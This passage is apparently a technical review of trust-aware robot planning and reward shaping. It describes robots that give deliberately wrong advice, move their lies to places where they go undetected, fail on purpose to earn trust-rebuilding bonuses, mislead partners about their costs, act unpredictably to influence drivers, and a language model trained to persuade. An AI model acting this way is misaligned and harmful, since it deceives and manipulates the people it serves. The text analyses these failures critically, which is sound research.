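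Doing the opposite of what a robot advises can also be rational. If the robot is wrong three times out of four and there are only two options, reversing its advice is right three times out of four. A person who noticed the pattern could read "no gear" as "gear", and the two would work together quite well. This fails with a third option, because the advice no longer has a single opposite. A person who notices that a robot is usually wrong may also well switch it off, which the simulation doesn't allow. Guo and colleagues warn that manipulation could lead people to abandon the robot.

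How sure would a robot need to be before wrong advice paid off? Let $p$ be its probability that this person does the opposite when not following advice, with $1-p$ for using their own judgement. Recommending gear, instead of recommending against it, changes the chance that the person wears gear by

$$(1-p)\,\theta+p\,(2\theta-1)=\theta-p\,(1-\theta).$$

In the current round, honest advice is better as long as $p$ is below $\theta/(1-\theta)$. This limit is one half at a trust of 0.33, but only 0.11 at a trust of 0.1. A planner could therefore choose to lie to a very distrustful person on weak evidence, because honest advice affects that person so little that giving it up seems to sacrifice little.

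### A trust term that switches on and off

Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) tried to fix the same problem with *ToP-ToM*, a trust-aware robot policy with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. They made the trust term depend on what the robot thinks its partner believes. Their setting is a simulated version of the card game Cheat, in which an opponent puts cards face down and announces what they are, and the robot's partner decides whether to call the bluff. The robot advises the partner and secretly knows whether the opponent is cheating.

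Trust again follows a Beta model, but it changes only if the partner calls, because otherwise the cards stay face down and wrong advice goes unnoticed.

The team earns 0.1 points per card for getting rid of its own cards and leaving the opponent with more. One robot learned from this team reward alone. Another also received the estimated trust level $T$, between 0 and 1, as a bonus at every step. The ToP-ToM robot received the bonus $T$ only when trust was at or below 0.5. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite condition, but the formula and the discussion of results both apply the bonus at low trust. All of these robots learned from 8,000 recorded games in which a robot had given random advice.

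| Robot's reward | Correct decisions at low trust | Correct decisions at high trust | Wrong advice that worked, opponent cheating | Wrong advice that worked, opponent honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team only | 73% | 74% | 3,484 | 454 |
| Team plus trust, always | 54% | 70% | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| ToP-ToM | 42% | 72% | 192 | 1,468 |

The last two columns count cases in which the robot gave wrong advice and a distrustful partner did the opposite, as the robot wanted. If the opponent was cheating, the partner called, and the cards showed that the advice was false. If the opponent was honest, the partner didn't call, so the cards stayed face down and nobody could detect the wrong advice. The ToP-ToM robot gave far less wrong advice that the cards exposed, but 88 per cent of its successful wrong advice was undetectable, compared with 12 per cent for the team-only robot.

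Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance between trust and performance, and recommend reverse psychology when the partner distrusts the robot and the opponent is honest. A less favourable reading is that the robot learned from the trust bonus where it could mislead its partner without losing trust, because a reward based on estimated trust penalises only deception that lowers the estimate. In the two-state model, this means the robot moved its betrayals to places where the detection probability $q$ is zero.

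The switch also gives the robot a reason to keep trust just below one half. At a trust of 0.49 it collects 0.49 points per step, worth about five cards, and at 0.51 it collects nothing. The reported accuracies are consistent with this. ToP-ToM's overall accuracy was 63 per cent, which implies that about 30 per cent of its decisions came at low trust. For the robot that always received the bonus, the same calculation gives roughly one in eight. These shares are approximate because the accuracies are rounded, but ToP-ToM does not appear to have been better at keeping trust high. At low trust, ToP-ToM's partner was also correct less often than a partner given random advice, who was right 53 per cent of the time.

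### Paying for the level of trust

Rewarding an agent for the level of trust treats a means as an end. Chen and colleagues' trust-maximising robot scored worse on the task than the one that maximised performance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that this mistake can do severe damage even when the mistaken reward is small.

Their example has three states. An agent usually waits in an ordinary state that gives no reward. Occasionally it reaches a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per round, and from there it can move on to a large prize before returning to the ordinary state. If the prize gives a reward of 100 and the wait averages 100 rounds, going for the prize earns about 1 per round. If the designer changes the stepping stone's reward to 5 because it leads to the prize, the agent stays there forever to collect 5 per round.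 It never reaches another prize, and under the original rewards it loses 1 per round, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their example, but they expect similar trouble when the real goal can't be reached often and the means to it is easy to keep. Trust can be such a means. A table-clearing robot rewarded for high trust in every round would have a reason to keep lifting plastic bottles and putting them back down, and never to risk moving the wine glass.

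### Paying only for increases

Rewarding a robot for increases in trust avoids rewarding it for trust it already has. But if the designer doesn't also penalize decreases, the robot can earn more reward by lowering trust and then rebuilding it.

Take the Beta model with the usual weights and a person who starts at (100, 50). The robot could succeed in all 15 rounds, and its bonus is proportional to the total of all rises in trust:

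| Plan | Final trust | Total of rises | Rises minus falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 successes | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1 failure, then 14 successes | 0.774 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| 2 failures, then 13 successes | 0.719 | 0.192 | 0.052 |

Failing twice leaves the person with less trust but gives the robot a larger bonus, because the bonus rewards the robot for rebuilding trust it destroyed. The increase is small, so deliberate failure would benefit only a robot that loses little by failing or one whose bonus is heavily weighted. Guo and colleagues' flat bonus doesn't have this flaw, since a success earns the same amount however far trust rises, and a failure only wastes a round.

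Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a well-known earlier case of the same mistake. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

### Why a neutral bonus can't correct manipulation

Charging for decreases closes the loophole. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential $P(s)$, which is any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus

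$$F=\gamma P(s')-P(s).$$

For trust, $P$ could be ten times the person's current level. Over $N$ rounds, each state's potential enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma P(s_{t+1})-P(s_t)\right]=\gamma^{N}P(s_N)-P(s_0).$$

If the interaction never ends and $P$ is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. This leaves $-P(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

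A potential-based bonus can speed up learning, but it can't stop a robot from manipulating users. If wrong advice is optimal for the task reward, it is still optimal after the designer adds the bonus. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward of another form can change the best policy in some decision problem, unless one assumes more about the problem. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potentials remain the only form sure to preserve the best policy, even if the guarantee has to cover a much smaller set of transition rules. A designer who wants a trust term to correct behaviour must therefore change the objective and accept that the robot will sometimes give up task reward for the trust term.

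When a mission has a fixed end, however, the term $\gamma^N P(s_N)$ remains, so the agent's total reward also depends on the potential of its final state. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) treats this term as an unwanted bias, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes it by requiring the potential to be zero in every final state.

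Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, use the leftover on purpose. The designer first decides on $\varepsilon$, the most task reward the team can afford to lose. For the protective-gear mission they then choose a potential proportional to the good experiences $a$:

$$P=\frac{\gamma^{-N}\varepsilon}{N w_s}\,a,$$

where $w_s$ is the amount that a success adds to $a$. Putting this into the sum above shows what the robot is really working for. Apart from a constant, the whole bonus comes to $\varepsilon/N$ for each correct recommendation. Two policies can therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in bonus, so the robot will never sacrifice more than $\varepsilon$ of task reward to earn it. Unlike the 2021 bonus, this one doesn't fade. Later task rewards count for less because of discounting, while a correct recommendation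 is worth the same at every site, so honesty becomes relatively more valuable towards the end.

In the simulation, the robot with $\varepsilon=0$ gave wrong advice whenever trust was below about one half. At $\varepsilon=30$ it was also honest with people whose trust was somewhat lower, and at $\varepsilon=300$ it was honest in most cases. On a 15-site mission, $\varepsilon=30$ would amount to 2 points per correct recommendation and $\varepsilon=300$ to 20, while wrong advice can save about 16 points at a trust of 0.33.

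At the largest setting, starting states with low trust had a higher total value than those with high trust, which looks alarming. Guo and colleagues suggest that low-trust states offer more room to earn the bonus. But each success earns the same here whatever the level of trust. A better explanation comes from a way of splitting the bonus given in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026):

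$$F=\left[P(s')-P(s)\right]-(1-\gamma)P(s').$$

The second part is a penalty for being in a state with a high potential. If a person starts with many good experiences, the robot receives that penalty from the beginning. This lowers the value of the starting state but gives the robot no reason to destroy trust, because the sum over the whole mission still rises with every success.

A potential-based reward for raising a belief works the same way whether or not the belief is true. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to persuade simulated listeners and rewarded it after each turn for the change in the listener's belief, measured by questions such as whether the listener felt more open to the proposal. They rejected a reward for the level of belief because it would reward the persuader for openness the listener already had. They also added a reward for the listener's final decision, since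 otherwise the persuader might keep improving the listener's mood without asking for a commitment. The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5 per cent of test conversations, compared with 35.8 per cent for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn reward. The listeners were language models, so the result may not carry over to people. But it shows that rewarding improvements in someone's attitude can train persuasion effectively, and the belief reward does not depend on whether the listener should have been persuaded.

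### Paying for calibration

A reward for calibrated trust, like the one Lee and colleagues gave their shopping robot, seems to solve this problem. The 2023 framework can include such a reward through a potential that rises as trust approaches a target $t^*$.

This reward can go wrong if the target $t^*$ is badly chosen. In the protective-gear simulation, the robot that gives wrong advice on purpose is correct about a quarter of the time, and people's trust in it settles at 0.22, close to its actual record. A designer who set $t^*$ to that record would reward the robot for being as unreliable as people think it is. The target has to be the accuracy the robot is capable of, here about 75 per cent, so that deliberate failure widens the gap between trust and target.

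Even an honest robot would miss that target by 0.15, since trust in it settles at 0.60 when people count failures double. A strong calibration reward would then give the robot a reason to look for other ways to raise trust. Explaining that some sites are unpredictable would be a good way, but hiding a few failures would earn the same reward.

### Constraining the agent instead

A designer can also leave trust out of the reward and restrict what the agent may do, for example by forbidding it from influencing the person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this restriction in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model where an AI system's actions can change the person's state of mind, including the preferences and beliefs they use to judge the system. Such influence matters for trust whenever the reward comes from people's ratings, because an agent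 that changes how people see it also changes its own reward.

In one example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but once converted he rates every further conspiracy at +100. A system that maximizes the total of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A shorter horizon prevents this but fails in another example, where clickbait earns a high rating now and erodes the user's trust in later recommendations. There, a system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait and one that looks further ahead avoids it, so no horizon is safe for every kind of influence.

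Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The strictest requires the person's state of mind to develop exactly as it would have if the system had done nothing. Under that objective, the best policy in most of their examples is to do nothing. An adviser on protective gear would have the same problem, because every correct recommendation raises the person's trust.

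Another of their objectives allows influence as long as every version of the person, before and after the influence, would rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. This can also rule out almost every policy when the versions disagree, as Bob's do. It should be easier to satisfy in the gear task, where trusting and distrustful people both want to finish quickly and unhurt. But it wouldn't rule out lying. If wrong advice kept a distrustful person safer, every version would approve, unless the designer counted being lied to as a harm in itself.

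The simplest constraint is that the robot must recommend whatever it believes is best. The 2021 simulation gives a good estimate of how this affects the score, because the robot that expected disuse behaved honestly. At low initial trust, honesty lowers its score by 110 points if people do the opposite of its advice and raises it by 98 if they use their own judgement. The rule doesn't rely on an estimate of trust, so errors in that estimate can't affect it, and it forbids even undetectable lies. It is harder to apply when an agent can choose more than its recommendations. A robot that also chose the order of the sites could give honest advice at every site and still start with those where it was least likely to be wrong.

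## Agents that mislead or unsettle people to influence them

The robots that deliberately dropped bottles or gave wrong advice shared a score with the people they misled. When a robot and a person have different goals, a robot that can predict what the person will believe can use those predictions to gain at the person's expense.

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, study a robot that knows what a person wants, while the person doesn't know what the robot wants. The person watches the robot and forms a belief about its objective, such as how much it dislikes effort. This belief is the hidden state, and the robot's actions can change it. The paper assumes that the robot knows the person's starting belief and how the person learns, so the robot can calculate the current belief instead of estimating it. Its planning problem is therefore an MDP with the person's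 belief as part of the state.

### Bringing one plate instead of two

In the main example, a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. In each round, only one of them can carry plates, and can bring up to two. The carrier loses $cu^2$ points for bringing $u$ plates, where $c$ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. At the end, each scores one point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it.

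A second plate adds one point and raises the carrier's penalty from $c$ to $4c$. A carrier therefore brings two plates if $c$ is below 1/3, one if it is between 1/3 and 1, and none if it is above 1. Here both would be willing to bring two, and Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot then carries them.

The robot's plan depends on which of four kinds of person it expects:

- An informed person already knows the robot's cost.
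- A teachable person will believe whatever cost the robot chooses.
- A rational person doesn't know the cost, but understands that the robot may be acting to influence their belief.
- A trusting person doesn't know the cost either, and learns about it by assuming that the robot acts as it would if they did know.

The rational person's response depends on what they believed beforehand. The other three cases come out as follows:

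| Person | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Teachable | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

An informed person leaves all the carrying to the robot. With a teachable person, the robot does nothing, but this is wishful thinking because the robot gets the belief it wants without acting to produce it. With a trusting person, the robot has to produce the belief through its actions. It brings one plate, as a robot with a cost above 1/3 would, so the person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two plates in the next round. The robot gives up 0.4 points in the first round and gains 0.8 in the second.

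This exploits trust in the sense used here. The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four.

The example depends on an assumption about who carries plates in each round. In the second round, the person earns 1 point by bringing two plates, the same as they would earn by letting a high-cost robot bring one, so a less obliging person could wait for the robot. Losey and Sadigh acknowledge that they assume both sides settle on the same equilibrium, which real people and robots may not do.

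### Why a rational person is harder to mislead

A rational person who sees a robot bring one plate asks which robots would gain from bringing only one. If this gets the person to bring two plates later, a robot with cost $c$ earns $3-c$, compared with $4-8c$ if it does all the carrying itself. Bringing one plate is better whenever $c$ is above 1/7. Robots with costs between 1/7 and 1/3 would be pretending, and those between 1/3 and 1 would not.

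Suppose the person initially thinks any cost between 0 and 1.5 is equally likely. About 22 per cent of the robots that bring one plate would be pretending. The rational person's average estimate of the cost is 4/7, lower than the trusting person's 2/3 but well above 1/3. Both people help, and the payoffs are 2.8 and 2 in either case.

Now suppose the person starts out confident that the robot's cost is low. If the probability falls exponentially as cost rises, and the average cost is about 0.1, only 3.6 per cent of robots have a cost above 1/3. About 85 per cent of the robots with a reason to bring one plate would be pretending, so a rational person who saw one plate would still think the robot could easily carry two, and wouldn't help. The robot can foresee this, so it brings two plates in both rounds, and the payoffs are 2.4 and 4.

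A trusting person with the same confident belief is still deceived. They apply Bayes' rule correctly, but their model of the robot wrongly rules out pretending. They therefore conclude from a single plate that the cost must be above 1/3, however unlikely they thought that was before.

Trust here means assuming that the robot isn't acting to influence you, which is closer to what Mayer and colleagues call integrity than to ability. A model that tracked only ability might record a fall in trust when the robot brought one plate, just as the robot was taking advantage of the person's trust.

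### Misleading people to keep them involved

Losey and Sadigh see a possible benefit in this kind of influence. Rehabilitation robots often help too much, so patients leave the work to them. A robot that seems less willing to help could get a patient to do more.

In one simulation, a robot and a person push a table towards a goal, and each wants to save effort. A robot that expects a trusting person starts by pulling the table the wrong way. The person concludes that the robot cares little about reaching the goal and takes over. Both do better than when the robot plans for an informed or a teachable person. But the simulated people start with a large error, putting the robot's dislike of effort at about 0.1 when it averages 5, so the wrong-way pull moves their estimate in the right direction. If the person doesn't learn from the robot's actions, the pull wastes effort and can leave the robot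 worse off.

Losey and Sadigh also had 10 volunteers use a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. Each did five trials with a robot that always helped and five with one that began by pushing the pole off balance. Both robots were meant to keep the pole upright, but the disruptive one was also meant to increase the person's involvement. Participants spent more of the time controlling the cart with the disruptive robot (t(9) = 4.8, p < .001), and the pole stayed upright for less time (t(9) = 3.1, p < .05).

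The survey is better evidence than the extra effort that participants' beliefs had changed, since anyone has to work harder to balance a pole that a robot is pushing over. On a 7-point scale, participants rated their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pole upright at 5.60 for the helpful robot and 3.45 for the disruptive one. They felt they understood the two robots' objectives about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, p = .38), so the disruptive robot misled them without making them noticeably less confident.

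A physiotherapist may also hold back help to make a patient work, but can tell the patient so. The study didn't test a robot that announced it would help less. If that worked equally well, there would be no need to mislead anyone. A robot that maximised involvement could also keep pushing a patient who needed to rest.

### People also take advantage of robots

People exploit robots too, especially robots that predictably give way. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played 20 rounds of an online game in which they met a self-driving car at a one-lane bridge. They earned up to 13 cents a round and lost a cent for every two seconds they took to cross. The car had the right of way in half of the rounds, but in the control group it always backed off if the person drove onto the bridge. Sixteen of the 18 people in this group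 forced it back at least once, and all 16 did so again. In the same group, 32 per cent called their own driving fair, while 91 per cent called the car's driving fair.

This tendency may not be universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States in one-round games played for money. The Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. The Japanese participants treated humans and machines alike.

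Similar behaviour occurs on real roads. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a driver who goes out of turn at stop signs because she knows Waymo's driverless cars will stop for her. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reports that Waymo has since made its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

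Assertive behaviour can also lose its effect once people know what to expect. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested a simulated car that tried to slow people down, for instance by merging in front of them. It planned each encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and assumes the other will make the best reply. Forty-five people took part online and 10 drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person had 36 encounters with the car. By the end, the online participants passed the car more often and the drivers got further along the road (both p < .001). The drivers had practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so better driving skills are unlikely to explain the change.

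### Influence through unpredictability

Sagheb and colleagues' solution was to make the robot harder to predict. In the version that worked best in simulation, the robot gets a bonus for keeping the person unsure whether it wants to avoid a collision. Entropy measures this uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question to which the person gives probability $p$, it is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

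It is 0 when the person is certain, 0.47 when $p$ is 0.9, and 1 when $p$ is 0.5. The paper acknowledges that such a robot may mislead people to maintain its influence.

The team tested this with 11 people who carried blocks across a room while a drone crossed their path. An ordinary drone always gave way at the same distance, while an unpredictable one sometimes gave way early and sometimes waited until the person was close. The unpredictable drone spent much less time backing up (t(327) = 13.02, p < .001), although this test treats many crossings by the same few people as independent. People seemed to give way to the ordinary drone less as they got to know it, but this change was not significant (p = .09). The study is therefore better evidence that unpredictability increases influence than that it makes influence last.

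Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, generalise the problem. They model the person's action $a^H$ and two hidden variables, $z$ and $\phi$, as

$$a^H_t=\pi(s_t,z_t),\quad z_{t+1}=g_s(s_t,a^R_t,a^H_t,z_t,\phi_t),\quad \phi_{t+1}=g_l(s_t,a^R_t,a^H_t,\phi_t).$$

Here $s$ is the visible state of the road, $a^R$ is the robot's action, and $z$ is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The rules by which the person changes strategy, such as "slow down if the car merges", are contained in $\phi$. These rules can also change. For example, a driver the car has cut off many times may start speeding up to block it. The robot sees $s$ and has to infer $z$ and $\phi$ from what the person does.

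Earlier methods simplify this model. The Stackelberg car leaves out $\phi$ and assumes the person can foresee its planned moves. Other methods learn how $z$ changes but keep $\phi$ fixed, so they have to start learning again when the person adopts new rules.

In one simulation, drivers became aggressive if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, and became defensive again after a crash. Anticipating the first change gives a planner an incentive to merge less often. Anticipating the second gives it a perverse incentive to crash, and only the collision penalty counteracts this. The full planner had fewer collisions than the Stackelberg car and slowed drivers more.

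Real drivers also made less progress with the full planner than with the Stackelberg car, with or without random noise added to it (both p < .001). The 20 participants each drove 30 encounters with every controller on a highway and another 30 at an intersection. They found the full planner the hardest to predict, even though its reward included no bonus for unpredictability.

### Weighing influence against trust

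*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, published in July 2026, tries to reduce the harm unpredictability does to trust. Its fast variable $z$ describes how much the driver currently cares about getting ahead compared with avoiding a crash. Its slow variable $\phi$ describes how the driver sees the robot car, from assertive at 0 to likely to give way at 1. Drivers who expect the car to give way tend to speed up and block its merge.

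The car estimates both variables with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a large set of weighted guesses. BAIT keeps 20 guesses about $\phi$, each with its own 50 guesses about $z$. At every step, the filter shifts the guesses slightly to allow for change, then gives more weight to those that make the driver's recent actions likely. If the driver speeds up to close a gap, for example, the filter gives more weight to guesses that the driver cares strongly about progress, and to the values of $\phi$ paired with them. When the cars are close enough to be negotiating over the lane, the filter also uses the gap between them and how fast it is closing as evidence about $\phi$.

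The planner samples 100 possible sequences of actions and predicts how each would change $\phi$. It effectively rules out any sequence with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge. For the rest, it calculates

$$C=\beta C_{\text{infl}}+(1-\beta)C_{\text{trust}},$$

$$C_{\text{infl}}=0.8\,(1-H(\phi))^2+0.2\,\phi^2,\qquad C_{\text{trust}}=0.9\,H(\phi)^2+0.1\,(1-\phi)^2.$$

At $\beta=1$ the car cares only about influence, and at $\beta=0$ only about trust. Lower costs are better:

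| What the driver expects | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| The car will certainly give way ($\phi=1$) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The car is equally likely to do either ($\phi=0.5$) | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The car will certainly not give way ($\phi=0$) | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A switching version uses $\beta=0$ by default. It changes to $\beta=1$ if fewer than 60 per cent of its last five merges succeeded, or if $\phi$ exceeds 0.7, and changes back when neither condition holds. The default encourages drivers to expect the car to give way, and once they expect this strongly enough, the car starts to act unpredictably. Acting unpredictably is easier to justify when drivers are blocking the car, but the rule for $\phi$ applies whether or not they are.

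Thirty people drove 20 merges with each version in a simulator and then rated it on 7-point scales. The medians were:

| Version | Trust | Comfort | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent ($\beta=0$) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Pure influence ($\beta=1$) | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The switching car held drivers back more than the transparent one did (p < 0.01). The study found no significant difference between the switching car and the pure-influence car (p = 0.811), although in simulation pure influence held drivers back more (p < 0.001). Drivers trusted the switching car more than the pure-influence car (p = 0.0128), but its median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale. It was also less comfortable and harder to anticipate than the transparent car.

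### What the trust ratings measure

Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trusted this AV to behave safely during our interactions". This measures how safe they felt, whereas trust has so far meant expecting the car to help them reach a goal. For example, you can trust a bus driver not to hit you without expecting the driver to let you into the lane.

The trust cost in the planner mostly measures predictability, so a reliably selfish car counts as almost fully trustworthy. A driver who is certain that the car will never give way adds only 0.10 to the cost, far less than a driver who is unsure.

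The transparent car was both more predictable and more willing to give way, so either could explain its higher ratings. Testing a predictable but assertive car would separate the two explanations, but the study did this only in simulation. Simulated drivers made as much progress against that car (1,963 units in total) as against the transparent car (1,958), and much more than against the pure-influence car (1,534). The paper concludes that influence depends on predictability rather than on whether drivers expect the car to give way. However, its simulated drivers were programmed to be cautious when unsure about the car and to become aggressive after a few steps of being nearly certain, whether they expected it to give way or not. This largely guarantees the result, whereas a real driver who is certain that a car won't stop has a good reason to let it in.

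### Influence that people can see coming

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, say that deliberate unpredictability can be criticised as "strategic dishonesty". They propose a car that publicly commits to a rule for its signals. In their example, a car at an intersection intends to go 20 per cent of the time and to wait otherwise, and it can signal by nudging forward. With their payoffs, a human driver should hold back if the car is at least 40 per cent likely to go.

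The car always nudges when it intends to go, and sometimes when it intends to wait. Trust here is the weight $\theta$ that the driver gives to the signal:

$$\text{driver's belief}=(1-\theta)\times 0.2+\theta\times\text{the probability that Bayes' rule gives}.$$

If $\theta$ is below 0.25, no signal can raise the belief to 40 per cent. At $\theta=0.6$, the car can nudge about 22 per cent of the times it intends to wait, and drivers will still hold back whenever it nudges.

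Bluffs then make up 47 per cent of the car's nudges. The other 53 per cent are genuine, which is still enough to make holding back worthwhile, so even a driver who kept count wouldn't learn to ignore the signal. But with the paper's payoffs, the driver averages 0.45 per encounter, compared with 0.8 if the car nudged only when it meant to go. Announcing the rule makes the influence transparent but doesn't make it good for the driver. Peng and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with a fixed level of trust that the car already knew.

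None of these planners is designed to advance the person's goals for their own sake. Losey and Sadigh's robot has access to the person's reward function, but uses it only to predict what the person will do. In the driving studies by Sagheb and colleagues, drivers earned points for speed while the car lost the same number, so their goals were opposed except for avoiding collisions. The BAIT planner accounts for safety and the driver's beliefs, but not the driver's time.

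Giving the person's payoff even a small weight can change the best plan. Suppose the plate-carrying robot adds $w$ times the person's payoff to its own. Pretending is then worth $2.8+2w$ and honestly carrying everything is worth $2.4+4w$, so honesty is better when $w$ is above 0.2.

Cooper and colleagues tried a predictable penalty to stop drivers from forcing the car off the bridge. In the round after an offence, the car honked and blocked the bridge long enough to limit the driver's pay to 2 cents. If the driver then respected the right of way, the car returned to normal. Of the 31 people in this group who forced the car back at least once, 14 never did it again, while everyone in the control group who did it once did it again (p = .0016). The horn may have contributed, because without it participants hadn't understood why the car was behaving this way.

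Drivers who respected the right of way never faced the penalty, because Cooper and colleagues programmed the car with a rule that protected them. If the car had only maximised its own payoff, its best strategy would have been to take the bridge first every time.

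## Reputation as a belief about what kind of agent one faces

A self-interested agent could have its own reason to punish people the way Cooper and colleagues' car did, if taking a loss now would make others back off later. Economists worked out when this benefits the agent by studying a shop that starts price wars to scare away competitors. Their answer also applies to reputations for honesty.

### The chain-store paradox

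The economist Reinhard Selten described the case in 1978. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival enters, the chain can either share the market or fight with ruinous price cuts. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs, with $a$ above 1 and $b$ between 0 and 1:

| | Rival's payoff | Chain's payoff |
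|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | $0$ | $a$ |
| Rival enters, chain shares | $b$ | $0$ |
| Rival enters, chain fights | $b-1$ | $-1$ |

Fighting lowers the chain's payoff by 1 compared with sharing, and keeping one later rival out raises it by $a$, so the chain gains overall from a fight that deters even one rival. But the number of towns is known, so the backward reasoning applied to Cabral's seller also applies here. Every rival enters, and the chain shares every time.

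Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, shows how odd this is with an example in which there are 1,000 towns and the chain has fought each of the first 100 rivals. By the backward argument, rival 101 should still expect the chain not to fight, although that forecast has just been wrong 100 times in a row. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace the problem to common knowledge, which the backward argument also needed in the prisoner's dilemma. Under common knowledge, each player is certain of the facts of the game, certain that the others are certain, and so on without end. A rival with that certainty will make the same forecast no matter how many price wars have occurred.

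### A small doubt

In Kreps and Wilson's version, rivals are no longer certain what kind of chain they face. They give a small probability $\mu$ to the chain being tough, meaning that it enjoys fighting and will fight in every town. This probability is the chain's reputation. Milgrom and Roberts get much the same result by letting rivals suspect that the chain follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting, whatever its incentives. Game theorists call a player that follows such a rule a commitment type.

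An ordinary chain would rather share a town with a rival than fight, but sharing even once would reveal that it isn't tough, because a tough chain never shares. Every later rival would then enter, and the chain would earn nothing more. So while many towns remain, the ordinary chain fights any rival that enters, as a tough one would. Rivals foresee this and stay out.

The chain deters its rivals without deceiving them. If $\mu$ is 0.1, rivals think it 90 per cent likely that the chain would rather share the market. They stay out anyway, because at this stage an ordinary chain would also fight if they entered. Since nobody enters, rivals learn nothing new about the chain, and $\mu$ stays at 0.1.

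Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that the reputation effect can survive even when every rival knows the chain is ordinary, as long as the rivals are unsure whether the others know it.

### The last few towns

With $n$ towns left, including the present one, a rival in equilibrium stays out if $\mu$ is above $b^n$ and enters if it is below. In Kreps and Wilson's example, $b=1/2$ and $\mu=0.1$. Since 0.1 lies between 1/16 and 1/8, rivals stay out until three towns are left, so a chain with 1,000 towns would keep its monopoly in the first 997. If rivals thought there was only one chance in a thousand that the chain was tough, they would still stay out until nine towns were left.

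The rival in the third town from the end enters. A tough chain always fights, and an ordinary chain fights with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of a fight is $0.1+0.9\times\tfrac13=0.4$. If the chain shares, it shows that it is ordinary, and the last two rivals enter as well. If it fights, Bayes' rule raises its reputation to $0.1/0.4$, or 0.25.

The next rival is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out with probability $1/a$. If it enters, an ordinary chain again fights with probability 1/3, and a second fight would raise the chain's reputation to 0.5. In the last town, an ordinary chain always shares.

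Only random choices are consistent here, although they look artificial. Suppose the ordinary chain were sure to share with three towns left. A fight would then prove that the chain was tough and scare off both remaining rivals, so the ordinary chain would do better to fight. Now suppose it were sure to fight. A fight would then reveal nothing about the chain's type, its reputation would stay at 0.1, and the next rival would enter anyway, so the ordinary chain would gain nothing by fighting. The next rival also chooses at random, which keeps the ordinary chain indifferent between fighting and sharing, since by fighting it gives up 1 for a $1/a$ chance of gaining $a$.

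This equilibrium depends on how rivals interpret a move they didn't expect. Kreps and Wilson rule out beliefs under which a fight makes the chain look weaker. Without that condition, they can construct a two-town case in which the chain is probably tough, but even a tough chain shares in the first town because the last rival would take a fight as a sign of weakness.

Similar reasoning shows how reputation can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, recounts a result by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson in which each player suspects that the other may be a type that mechanically plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. If the game is long enough, two ordinary players cooperate for most of it, however small the suspicion.

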